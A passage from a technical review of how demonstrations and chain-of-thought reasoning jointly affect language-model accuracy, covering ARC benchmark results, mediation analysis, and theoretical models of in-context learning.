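3. While the model writes that answer, replace the outputs of those heads with their outputs from a prompt whose demonstrations keep everything *before* the first zero. Leave the text of the chain unchanged.
4. Do the same with an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

If the model relies on the direct-answering route, its answer to the query above should change from [53, 40, 93] to [18, 91, 89, 21], and replacing random heads should not have this effect. The experimenter could then leave the heads unchanged and rewrite the rule stated in the chain. An answer that follows the rewritten rule would be evidence for the explicit route.

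Blocking attention from the answer tokens to the demonstrations would be simpler but could mislead. The tokens of the chain have already attended to the demonstrations, so their residual streams may carry the unstated rule to the answer. Accuracy could therefore remain high even if the written rule had no effect on the answer.

### Reasoning models in early 2025

The 16 models in the main experiment had no special training for long reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also used MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN to compare three models that had such training with four ordinary models that answered directly.

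| Model | Method | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direct answering | 28.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long reasoning | 26.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answering | 26.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Direct answering | 25.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Direct answering | 22.52 |
| o1-mini | Long reasoning | 18.68 |
| QwQ-32B | Long reasoning | 13.51 |

The researchers stress that long reasoning brought no advantage despite using about 40 times as many generated tokens. But comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model, is more encouraging, because training for long reasoning seems to have removed most of the loss in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 averaged only 12.8 per cent on these datasets when it wrote an ordinary chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than twice that, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's direct answers. It scored lower than those direct answers on COGS (24.0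 against 30.8 per cent) and higher on RAVEN (27.6 against 21.1 per cent).

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported a larger disadvantage for reasoning models in games with hidden rules, in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. Models read short transcripts of chess, poker, dice or blackjack and had to state the rules. Most models found over 90 per cent of the ordinary rules. For one unusual chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified it 55 to 65 per cent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts did so less than 25 per cent of the time.

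An implicit route that bypasses the stated rule can't explain this gap, because the stated rule was the answer. Jin and colleagues blame accumulating errors instead. In their model, the error $e_k$ after step $k$ of the chain is

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k \alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k \varepsilon_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ measures how well the step addresses what is still wrong, $\gamma_k$ is how far the model changes its mind, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. A useful step shrinks the old error but adds some noise. They argue that the expected squared error falls at first and rises after an optimal number of steps.

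Such a rise isn't inevitable. Suppose every step has $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and noise variance 1, and the squared error starts at 100. Its expected value is 25.3 after one step, 6.6 after two and 1.9 after three, and it then levels off at about 0.33. Longer chains do worse only if later steps are less relevant or noisier than earlier ones. That is plausible when a model has adopted a wrong rule, but it needs to be measured.

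The models compared also differ in more than whether they reason. The version of DeepSeek-R1 used in these games had 32 billion weights, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Zheng and colleagues changed only the prompt in their main experiment, so they provide better evidence that reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

### Current models on ARC

By mid-2025, models trained for long reasoning had a clear lead on ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. In ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, o3 scored 60.8 per cent at high effort, while the non-reasoning models Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 5.5 and 4.4 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored only 15.8 per cent, so reasoning training alone did not guarantee a high score.

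Comparisons within one model also favour more reasoning. Beger and colleagues tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler grid puzzles. With the grids written as text, o3 scored 68.3 per cent at low effort and 77.1 per cent at medium effort. The models' output grids matched their stated rules in over 90 per cent of the cases examined, unlike the answers in MiniSCAN. The explicit route may therefore have become more reliable, although this agreement doesn't prove that the models used the rules to produce the grids.

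The gains from effort continued in 2026. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists these results for a single model:

| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1, per cent | ARC-AGI-2, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| High | 87.0 | 56.0 |
| Maximum | 89.0 | 61.4 |

At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the best model answering directly scored 17.25 per cent on their selection of ARC puzzles. A general claim that reasoning harms rule learning is therefore out of date, at least for grid puzzles.

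Some successful systems do what Llama 3.1 405B failed to do with its list function. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write a program for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, test it and revise the result. They scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. It is unclear how much of this score comes from testing, since Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices. Access to Python didn't help o3 on ConceptARC puzzles in text form. At medium effort, it scored 75.6 per cent with the tool and 77.1 per cent without it.

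Current models can still find rules that work on only some inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each. The best open-weight reasoning model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48 per cent of the inputs, but every model solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model solved either all or none of the inputs in each puzzle, its two percentages would be equal. Models did worst on puzzles about counting and ordering.

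Mondorf and colleagues also found that a model's internal representations of puzzles cluster by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the detailed rules differ. These clusters resemble the unstated task information that the implicit route requires. But the evidence is correlational, and the researchers tested the language models only with reasoning switched on.

The current ARC results compare different amounts of reasoning or different models, and none includes a forced direct answer from the same model. They therefore can't show whether a short chain would still do worse than no chain, or what would happen on MiniSCAN and COGS. Repeating the original comparison on a current model would require forced direct answers, like those Ariel and colleagues used, because a model may still write out its reasoning when its thinking mode is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*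 (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a mathematics contest in its "no-think" mode, compared with 11,394 in its thinking mode.

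## Why accounts of demonstrations and of reasoning do not simply add

Zheng and colleagues used the same demonstrations with and without reasoning. Demonstrations can influence only the answer when a model answers directly, but when it reasons first, they also influence the chain of thought, which in turn influences the answer.

Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $x$ the query, $c$ a chain and $y$ an answer. The probability that a reasoning model gives the answer $y$ is a sum over all the chains it could write:

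$$p(y \mid D, x) = \sum_c p(c \mid D, x)\; p(y \mid c, D, x)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular chain, and the second is the chance that it gives the answer $y$ after that chain. Both are conditioned on the demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues write the same two factors for a single chain.

When a model answers directly, it writes no chain of reasoning, so the first factor drops out. Most of the known circuits for in-context learning explain this simpler case. They don't explain which chain a model will write, or how much the demonstrations still matter once 200 tokens of reasoning separate them from the answer.

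### Two routes from the demonstrations to the answer

Statisticians call this arrangement mediation. The direct effect of new demonstrations is the change in the answer when the demonstrations change but the chain stays the same. The mediated effect is the change in the answer that occurs because the new demonstrations change the chain.

An example is easier to follow if all chains are either sound or unsound. Let $q$ be the chance of a sound chain, $a$ the accuracy after a sound chain and $b$ the accuracy after an unsound one. Then

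$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose that with some old demonstrations 60 per cent of the model's reasoning chains are sound, and that it answers correctly after 90 per cent of sound chains and 50 per cent of unsound ones. It can be right after an unsound chain because it can often work out the answer from the question alone. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74 per cent.

A user now writes more careful demonstrations. These raise the share of sound chains to 70 per cent, but they also lead the model to copy its answer from the last line of its chain. The model is right 90 per cent of the time after a sound chain, but now only 10 per cent of the time after an unsound one. Accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent, even though the reasoning has improved.

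An experimenter could separate the two effects by pasting chains written with one set of demonstrations into prompts that contain the other set. If $a$ and $b$ don't depend on where a chain came from, the results would be:

| Accuracy, per cent | Chains written with old demonstrations | Chains written with new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Old demonstrations in the prompt | 74 | 78 |
| New demonstrations in the prompt | 58 | 66 |

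Measured from the old prompt, the direct effect is −16 points and the mediated effect is +4. These add up to −12, but the actual change is −8 because the new demonstrations make the answer depend more on the chain. Better chains add 8 points with the new demonstrations and only 4 without them. Adding the two effects would therefore give the wrong total even if each were measured perfectly.

Real models can show the same reversal. Ariel and colleagues placed five questions with bare answers before each GSM8K problem. These demonstrations raised average accuracy by 2.87 points when the researchers cut the models off after a few words, but lowered it by 5.67 points when they asked for only the answer without cutting the models off. The demonstrations likely discouraged the models from reasoning unprompted, since the share of answers longer than 16 tokens fell from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent. An account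 of how attention heads use demonstrations might have predicted the small gain in the first case, but it would have wrongly predicted a gain in the second.

### Measuring the two effects

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to chains of thought by changing the question rather than the demonstrations. For example, they changed "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune. They measured the direct effect by pairing the changed question with the original question's chain, and the mediated effect by pairing the original question with the changed question's chain. The table gives the resulting losses of accuracy in percentage points.

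| Task | Model | Direct effect | Effect through the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine facts) | ChatGPT | 9.1 | 15.3 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 1.0 | 56.3 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| Causal understanding | GPT-4 | 48.0 | 29.1 |

On GSM8K, almost the whole effect went through the chain of thought in ChatGPT, while the direct effect was larger in GPT-4. These models are old, but the difference shows that a split between direct and indirect effects measured on one model may not hold for another, even on the same task.

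*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) came closer to varying the demonstrations. In one test, black squares marked the correct option in four demonstrations. In the query, they marked an option the model had not originally chosen. The squares generally affected the marked option's probability more through the chain of thought than directly, even though the chains did not mention them. When metadata in the prompt stated the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. However, the squares changed only between 69 and 95 of 2,376 answers on the ARC-Easy science questions, depending on the model. They also appeared in the query, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

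The mediated effect can also build up at different speeds. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a misleading sentence to medical questions and collected 40 chains in which a distilled 14-billion-parameter model adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the sentence. They then removed the sentence from each question and added progressively longer parts of the chain after it. The model typically reached a 50 per cent chance of the wrong answer after 35 per cent of the chain when the sentence had given false evidence, and after 72 per cent when it had only asserted the answer. Some of that delay may be normal, since models often commit to an answer late and the study did not include chains from clean prompts for comparison.

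A prompt can change whether the chain of thought affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 questions in which 58 per cent of responses contained at least one step with a real effect on the answer. The share fell to 15 per cent when the prompt included a cue that suggested an answer. An estimate of $a$ and $b$ from one prompt may therefore be badly wrong for another.

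### The chain joins the context

Attention heads process the model's own text in the same way as the demonstrations, which is a problem for formulas fitted to direct answers. Gao and Gao's attention formula, for example, treats the influence of everything else in the prompt as a constant. During a chain of thought, each new token adds to that other text, so there is little reason to expect its influence to stay the same.

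In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades by placing the same human-written text after two different prompts and comparing the residual streams at each point in that text. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ is between about 0.55 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference after 1,000 tokens is a quarter of what it was after 100.

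Demonstrations may fade more slowly than this during a chain. Xiang's models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and the text was unrelated to the prompts, whereas examples remain useful while a model solves a problem. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) describes the effect of a prompt's framing on token probabilities with a curve that levels off above zero within the first 100 tokens, so some influence would remain however long the text became.

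Attention maps are hard to interpret, though they seem to offer a simpler test. Cheng and colleagues based their main illustration of weak attention to demonstrations on one head in the last layer, for one randomly chosen question. They also published averages over the heads in each layer, but no figures for how attention changes over the course of a chain. High attention to part of the context also does not always mean that a model needs the information there. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), deeper layers put up to 32.9 per cent of their attention on the system prompt at the start of the context, which looks like an attention sink.

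A better measurement would keep the chain fixed and change only the demonstrations. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) uses this method for other parts of a prompt. It compares each token's log-probability under the original and altered contexts, given the same preceding text, and adds up the differences. Applying this method to worked demonstrations would show which steps of a chain depend on them.

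### When one demonstration contradicts the rest

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied how a model chooses between conflicting demonstrations. In one task, the model has to infer an arithmetic operation, such as addition, from the demonstrations and apply it to new numbers. The researchers changed one demonstration to fit a different operation, such as multiplication.

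Across two tasks and four models of up to 8 billion weights, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58. It still fell when seven demonstrations were correct and only one was wrong. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B followed the wrong demonstration's operation 81 per cent of the time.

Probes detected both operations in the middle layers, but a clear preference for one appeared only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues traced the failure to two groups of heads. Heads in the early and middle layers attend too much to certain positions and are highly sensitive to wrong demonstrations there. Late heads then reduce their support for the correct operation. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by over 10 per cent.

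This account describes a conflict across layers, but in a chain of thought the conflict can also occur across steps. If the model writes "the operation is multiplication", a slight internal preference becomes a sentence that every later token can attend to. But the model could also test multiplication against the other seven demonstrations and reject it. Whether reasoning eases or worsens the conflict depends on which happens more often, and we can't determine that from the list of heads.

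### One token at a time, and no common variables

The circuit in *A Implies B* (2024) covers only the first answer token of a short logical proof. Even a circuit that predicted each token of a chain with 99 per cent accuracy, with independent errors, would reproduce a whole 200-token chain only 13 per cent of the time.

Many chains of thought are equally sound, so a forecaster doesn't need to predict the exact wording. But the forecaster then needs a way to add up the probabilities of all the sound chains, and a circuit for one token doesn't provide it.

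The explanations also predict different quantities. Gao and Gao predict attention to labels, Wurgaft and colleagues predict reliance on memorised tasks, and the theory of serial computation predicts which problems need a chain. None of these is $q$, $a$ or $b$, and no known equation converts, for example, a stronger function vector into a number of additional correct steps. Pan and colleagues likewise divide their survey into reasoning inside activations and reasoning in text, and pose separate research questions for each.

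Experiments could establish some of the missing connections. A researcher could ablate the function-vector heads only while the model writes its chain, and then only while it writes the final answer. The first ablation would show how much the heads contribute to $q$, and the second how much they contribute to $a$ and $b$.

### Errors that build up and errors that get fixed

If each step of a chain is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 30-step chain is free of errors about 55 per cent of the time (0.98³⁰). A small improvement in each step would then have a large effect on the whole chain. If demonstrations raised the success rate of each step to 99 per cent, about 74 per cent of chains would be free of errors.

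But models sometimes correct themselves. Let $e$ be the chance that a step introduces an error into a sound chain, and $r$ the chance that a step repairs an unsound one. The share of chains that are sound after each step is

$$s_{k+1} = (1-e)\,s_k + r\,(1-s_k)$$

With $e$ at 2 per cent and $r$ at 20 per cent, 91 per cent of chains are sound after 30 steps. Halving $e$ raises this to 95 per cent, a gain of 4 points instead of 19. The same demonstrations, with the same effect on each step, can therefore help a model that checks its work much less than one that never does.

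Neither rate is easy to estimate from the text of a chain. Bogdan and colleagues saw that some changes of course correct an answer that would have been wrong, while Zhao and colleagues found that some written self-checks have almost no effect on the answer.

The error rate isn't constant either. *DySCO* (2026) tested models on following a path through a list of links, and accuracy per step fell from nearly perfect to about 20 per cent when the context reached 32,000 tokens. Eight short demonstrations are far shorter than that, but 128 long ones might approach that length, and they could then make each step less reliable even as they show the model what to do. A model's ability to recover from errors also depends on which tokens it can still attend to. According to *Less Is More* (2025), when a model saves computation by attending only to selected tokens, small selection errors accumulate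 over thousands of steps, and later steps can't recover from the loss of a critical token.

### Training changes both routes

The training that models receive after learning to predict text may be why worked demonstrations no longer help most newer models with school mathematics. It can also change how much the answer depends on the chain. Paul and colleagues found that the chain affected the answer more in models trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-3.5-Instruct, than in models trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, Qwen3-32B, which has a mode for long reasoning, reacted to an answer in the metadata by writing chains that made that answer less likely. A forecast based on an earlier model could therefore be wrong about both the direction and the size of the mediated effect.

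### When one account is enough

A joint account would take a lot of work and may not be necessary. If one effect is much larger than the other, an account of that effect alone should predict accuracy well enough.

The formula for accuracy shows when this is true. If $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, the quality of the chain hardly matters. If they differ by 5 points, for example, a 20-point increase in sound chains adds only 1 point to accuracy, so a forecaster can concentrate on how demonstrations affect the answer directly. If demonstrations change $q$ but not $a$ or $b$, the forecaster only needs to predict the chains. If they change none of the three, an account of reasoning is enough. Recent models seem to be close to this last case on school mathematics, at least on average. An account of reasoning can still fail on individual questions, because demonstrations may correct some answers and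 spoil about as many others.

A forecaster has to know in advance which case applies. Results on GSM8K would have justified ignoring the direct effect for ChatGPT but not for GPT-4. Before relying on a single account, it would be sensible to fill in the four-cell table above for a sample of the intended prompts, and to repeat this for each new model.

A single account is least likely to be enough when the demonstrations contain something the model needs at several steps, such as an unfamiliar rule or the order in which to apply familiar ones. For example, Yin and Wang's small transformers needed both the demonstration and their own chain for each new letter.

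## Mathematical models that treat demonstrations and reasoning together

A joint account of demonstrations and reasoning steps needs a quantity that both change, and theorists have built several mathematical models around such a quantity. The most exact model covers linear regression, where the quantity is the error of a numerical estimate. Both more examples and more reasoning steps can reduce this error.

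### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that a linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. (Linear attention skips the normalisation that makes a head's weights add up to one.)

Suppose the hidden rule is "multiply by 3". The prompt contains two examples, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the query is 4. Gradient descent starts from a guess for the multiplier, say $w = 0$, and measures its squared error on the examples:

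$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2w - 6)^2$$

At $w = 0$ the slope of this error is −15, so a step of size 0.1 moves $w$ to 1.5. The prediction for the query is then 4 × 1.5 = 6, halfway to the right answer of 12.

The attention layer gets 6 without calculating $w$. It weights each example by the product of that example's input and the query, and adds up the answers in those proportions:

$$0.1 \times \left[(4 \times 1) \times 3 + (4 \times 2) \times 6\right] = 6$$

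The step size of 0.1 is stored in the layer's weights. A second step would move $w$ to 2.25 and a third to 2.625, so each step halves the remaining error. A model can take several steps in one forward pass if it has more layers, or any number of steps if it outputs its current estimate and takes it back as input.

### Reasoning steps that refine an estimate

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, treat this loop as a chain of thought. Their rule has $D$ unknown multipliers instead of one, and the prompt contains $L$ examples. Before the test, the model trains on $M$ other rules of the same kind. In training it makes a single update from zero, which amounts to answering directly. At test time it writes its estimate $\hat w_t$ as a new token and updates it again:

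$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \frac{D}{L}\,A\,X\left(X^\top \hat w_t - y\right)$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs of the examples and $y$ their answers. The matrix $A$ is the only part the model learns, and it decides how far to move in each direction. If the true multipliers are $w$, the error after $t$ steps is

$$w - \hat w_t = \left(I - \frac{1}{\alpha} A\,XX^\top\right)^{t} w$$

where $\alpha = L/D$ is the number of examples per unknown. Every step multiplies the error by the same matrix. In the example above, that matrix was just the number 0.5. With many unknowns, the error can shrink in some directions and grow in others, and it stays the same in directions about which the examples carry no information.

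This is enough to produce what Takanami and Pehlevan call overthinking. Suppose one part of the squared error starts at 9 and shrinks to a quarter of its previous value at each step, while another part starts at 0.01 and grows by 44 per cent per step. The total falls from 9.01 to 0.07 after five steps, then rises to 0.38 after ten.

Whether a long chain helps depends on the number of examples and the number of training tasks. Takanami and Pehlevan derive an exact formula for the error in the limit of large $D$, $L$ and $M$, and find the number of training tasks above which repeated steps stop amplifying errors. The table applies their formulas to a rule with 100 unknowns and noiseless training data.

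| Examples in the prompt | Training tasks needed for stable steps | Effect of a very long chain after 1,000 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | The error levels off at 56 per cent of its starting value |
| 120 | 1,850 | The error falls at first, then grows without limit |
| 200 | 350 | The error shrinks towards zero |

Fifty examples don't contain enough information to determine 100 unknowns, and no amount of reasoning can fix that. Going from 50 to 120 examples makes a long chain of reasoning harmful. When the number of examples is close to the number of unknowns, the examples provide very little information about some directions. Reasoning steps barely reduce the error in those directions, and a small flaw in $A$ is enough to make the error grow.

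With too few training tasks, reasoning can still help, but only up to a certain number of steps. Close to the threshold, halving the shortfall in tasks doubles the best number of steps but lowers the error at that number by only about 29 per cent. Above the threshold, more examples make each step more effective. With unlimited training tasks and no noise, each additional step in a long chain reduces the squared error to about 64 per cent of its previous value with four examples per unknown, and to about 22 per cent with sixteen.

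The theory also gives a definite value for the interaction between examples and reasoning. Under the same ideal conditions, the error formula yields these values, as shares of the error before any step:

| Squared error | One step (direct answering) | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples per unknown | 0.333 | 0.185 |
| Four examples per unknown | 0.200 | 0.072 |

Doubling the examples alone lowers the error by 0.133, and adding a second step alone lowers it by 0.148. If these gains added up, the combined error would be 0.052, but it is 0.072, so they overlap. In proportional terms, however, the additional examples make reasoning more effective, because the second step removes 44 per cent of the error with two examples per unknown and 64 per cent with four. The sign of the interaction depends on the scale, as it does for Kojima and colleagues' accuracies.

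Takanami and Pehlevan tested the theory on two less restricted models, one with fully trained linear attention and one with ordinary softmax attention, using 50 unknowns and chains of 20 steps. Both models showed all three patterns: steady improvement, levelling off, and improvement followed by harm. With softmax attention, the error fell more slowly than the exponential rate the theory predicts. The predicted boundaries between the patterns depend on an unproved mathematical condition, although simulations agree closely with the formulas.

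The main limitation is that every step of the task applies the same update to the whole estimate, whereas the steps of a word problem differ from each other. The prompts also contain only answers, so the theory can't predict what effect worked solutions would have.

In other proofs, the reasoning steps serve a different purpose. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can't reliably find the majority label among the k examples nearest to the query in one pass, for any odd k of three or more, but can learn to do it with a chain that selects one neighbour at a time and masks those already selected. *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (Yingcong Li et al., 2023) divides each step into filtering, which picks out the relevant part of the examples, and learning from that part. According to *Beyond the Prompt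 in Large Language Models*, this approach reduces the number of examples needed to learn a composite function.

### Averaging over tasks that fit the worked examples

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian approach that predicted the answers of small transformers on urns and Markov chains. Its model infers which task the demonstrations come from, and each demonstration includes the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

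In one of their prompts, the task is to double a country's telephone code. A bare demonstration gives only the answer for the US, 2, which would fit many tasks. A worked demonstration also includes the intermediate step, that the US code is 1. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 162 for Japan, whose code is 81, after two worked demonstrations, but failed after two bare ones.

Hu and colleagues assume that each training document contains several worked examples of one task, and that the demonstrations in the prompt are independent samples from one of these tasks. They prove that a model with unlimited training data and enough capacity averages over tasks, as Xie and colleagues proposed, weighting each task by its probability given the worked demonstrations.

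Suppose two candidate tasks are equally probable at the start. A bare demonstration is twice as probable under the right task as under the wrong one, and a worked demonstration is ten times as probable. Two bare demonstrations then give the right task a probability of 80 per cent, and two worked ones give it 99 per cent. Seven bare demonstrations would be needed to match the two worked ones.

A real model also has errors left over from training. Hu and colleagues therefore split the upper bound on the total error into a pretraining part and a prompting part. With a finite list of tasks and a query of the same kind as the demonstrations, the bound has the form

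$$\text{error} \;\le\; C\,e^{-\lambda n} + \text{pretraining error}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\lambda$ measures how easy it is to tell the right task from the most similar task that gives different answers. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first term halves with every seven demonstrations, and with $\lambda = 0.35$ it halves with every two. Showing more of each solution can't make two tasks harder to tell apart, so $\lambda$ is at least as large for worked demonstrations as for bare ones. The factor $C$ grows with the number of rival tasks and the number of steps, and it is larger for tasks that were rare in training. If the query comes from a different kind of task, such as a philosophical question after arithmetic examples, there is an additional error.

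On a logarithmic plot, the error should therefore fall in a straight line as demonstrations are added, then flatten out at the pretraining error. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to imitate small neural networks and decision trees from examples. The error fell in a roughly straight line up to about 20 demonstrations for the networks and 65 for the trees. This supports the predicted shape of the curve, but predicting how fast the error falls would also require a value for $\lambda$.

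For the neural networks, showing the values of the hidden units as the intermediate step reduced the error a lot, while showing the weights of the output layer helped only slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that the hidden values are the hard part of the function to learn.

### When worked examples make things worse

Hu and colleagues also prove that, for a perfectly trained model, worked demonstrations are at least as good as bare ones on average over all tasks and prompts, though individual tasks can be exceptions. They looked for an exception by testing GPT-4 on equations such as "Paris + Beijing = 118", where each city stands for its longitude (2 and 116). They used 200 test equations and put ten demonstrations in each prompt.

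| Demonstrations | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 59.5 |
| Full reasoning with longitudes | 81.5 |
| Some relevant steps left out | 70.5 |
| Demographic facts about the cities | 2.5 |
| Demographic facts and some useful steps | 66.0 |
| Demographic facts and both longitudes | 80.0 |

True but irrelevant facts reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 59.5 to 2.5 per cent, because it often used the demographic figures in its calculation. The theorem allows for such exceptions, but it doesn't predict which tasks will be exceptions or how much accuracy will fall. Someone relying on the average result would have chosen worked demonstrations, which would have been a bad choice for this task.

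The theory also shares a limitation with the earlier Bayesian formulas. In both, a perfectly trained model gains nothing from a chain of thought it writes itself, so worked demonstrations help only by identifying the task. The theory can therefore explain the large gains that Kojima and colleagues found without demonstrations only as a result of imperfect training.

Commercial models may also not be Bayesian in the required sense. Falck and colleagues (2024) found that models such as GPT-3.5 violated a condition that every Bayesian predictor satisfies, which is roughly that the order of the examples should make little difference to the prediction. Hu and colleagues reply that their theorem assumes training data generated by their own model of worked examples, and commercial models may not have been trained on such data. This defends the theorem, but it also means that the theorem guarantees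 nothing about those models.

### Familiar tasks in an unfamiliar order

*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* also objects to assuming that the training data already consists of worked solutions, because a theory that does so can't explain how step-by-step reasoning arises from ordinary text. It proposes instead that pretraining teaches simple tasks separately and that worked demonstrations show how to combine them. In the problem about Ana's pens, the steps would be a multiplication, a subtraction and a statement of the result. The model was trained on each of these, but perhaps never in this order.

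In this account, each worked demonstration provides evidence about every step. Suppose any two plausible sequences of tasks differ in more than $d$ steps. Apart from some constants, the part of the error bound due to uncertainty about the task is about $r^n$ for $n$ bare demonstrations and $r^{nd}$ for $n$ worked ones, where $r$ is small when the demonstrations are clear. With $r = 0.5$, four demonstrations and $d = 2$, these are about 0.06 and 0.004.

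The comparison is less favourable once the rest of the bound is included. One term is the mismatch between how probable the task sequences are in pretraining and at test time, divided by the probability of the entire prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens that each have a probability of one half, this division multiplies the mismatch by about $10^{30}$. The mismatch can't be zero for a new combination, because in this model pretraining never contains a sequence of different tasks. For almost any realistic prompt, the bound would therefore be far above 1, the largest possible error. The bound adds little support to the idea of recombining familiar steps, though the idea is still plausible and fits Yin and Wang's small transformers, which joined fragments that had only appeared separately in training.

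### A penalty for every unclear step

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* takes a third approach and analyzes how sharply a model's loss changes as the prompt changes. The loss here is the difference between the model's output and an ideal model's output. Its steepest rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant.

The paper illustrates this with the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". Tokyo and Paris are each the capital and the largest city of their country, so the answer could be Washington or New York. Replacing one example could change the answer, which means the loss is steep. The examples "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" fit only the largest-city reading, so small changes to that prompt should matter less.

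For a chain of $K$ steps, the informal version of the bound is

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} O\!\left(e^{L_k^2}\right)\,\varepsilon_k$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the model's worst loss on training prompts for step $k$, and $L_k$ is the Lipschitz constant for that step. A clear step has a small $L_k$. The penalty $e^{L_k^2}$ is 2.7 when $L_k$ is 1, about 55 when it is 2, and about 8,100 when it is 3.

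If three steps each have a training loss of 0.001 and $L_k = 1$, and the hidden constants are all 1, the bound is 0.008. If the demonstrations leave one step unclear, so that its $L_k$ rises to 2, the bound rises to 0.06. A chain should therefore help when it replaces one unclear or unfamiliar task with several steps that are both clear and familiar.

Some evidence that clear demonstrations matter comes from prompts without chains. In one task, two Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. The larger model scored 60.2 per cent with eight demonstrations that pointed to a single rule, but 20.2 per cent with eight ambiguous ones. Adding ambiguous demonstrations didn't help, since it had scored 26.5 per cent with only two. The researchers sorted the demonstrations by how many rules could explain them, which tests the general idea but doesn't measure $L$.

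### Two ways to split a seven-digit sum

To test the claim about chains, the researchers chose a task slightly beyond what a small model could do. They first fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on 20,000 six-digit additions. The goal was then to add seven-digit numbers by breaking the sum into steps. For 1,234,561 + 1,323,212, the two decompositions were:

| | Good decomposition | Poor decomposition |
|---|---|---|
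| Split the numbers | 1,234,560 + 1 and 1,323,210 + 2 | 1,000,000 + 234,561 and 1,000,000 + 323,212 |
| Add the large parts | (123,456 + 132,321) × 10 | 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 |
| Add the small parts | 1 + 2 | 234,561 + 323,212 |
| Combine | 2,557,773 | 2,557,773 |

The model did much better with the good decomposition than it did without a chain, but the poor decomposition made it do worse. With the poor one, accuracy fell further as the number of demonstrations rose towards five. This agrees with the bound, which predicts that a badly chosen chain can make the model do worse than it would without one.

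However, according to the appendix, the researchers gave the model extra fine-tuning on the steps of the good decomposition, with 10,000 examples for each step, but not on the steps of the poor one. (The main text gives the size of the extra training set as 500,000 samples.) The extra training could account for the whole gap. The poor decomposition also doesn't look much harder. Apart from sums with round millions, its hardest step is a six-digit addition, which the first round of fine-tuning had covered.

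The extra training may also explain why the poor decomposition performed worse with more demonstrations. A model that has just been trained to split off the last digit might have trouble when the prompt repeatedly demonstrates a different method.

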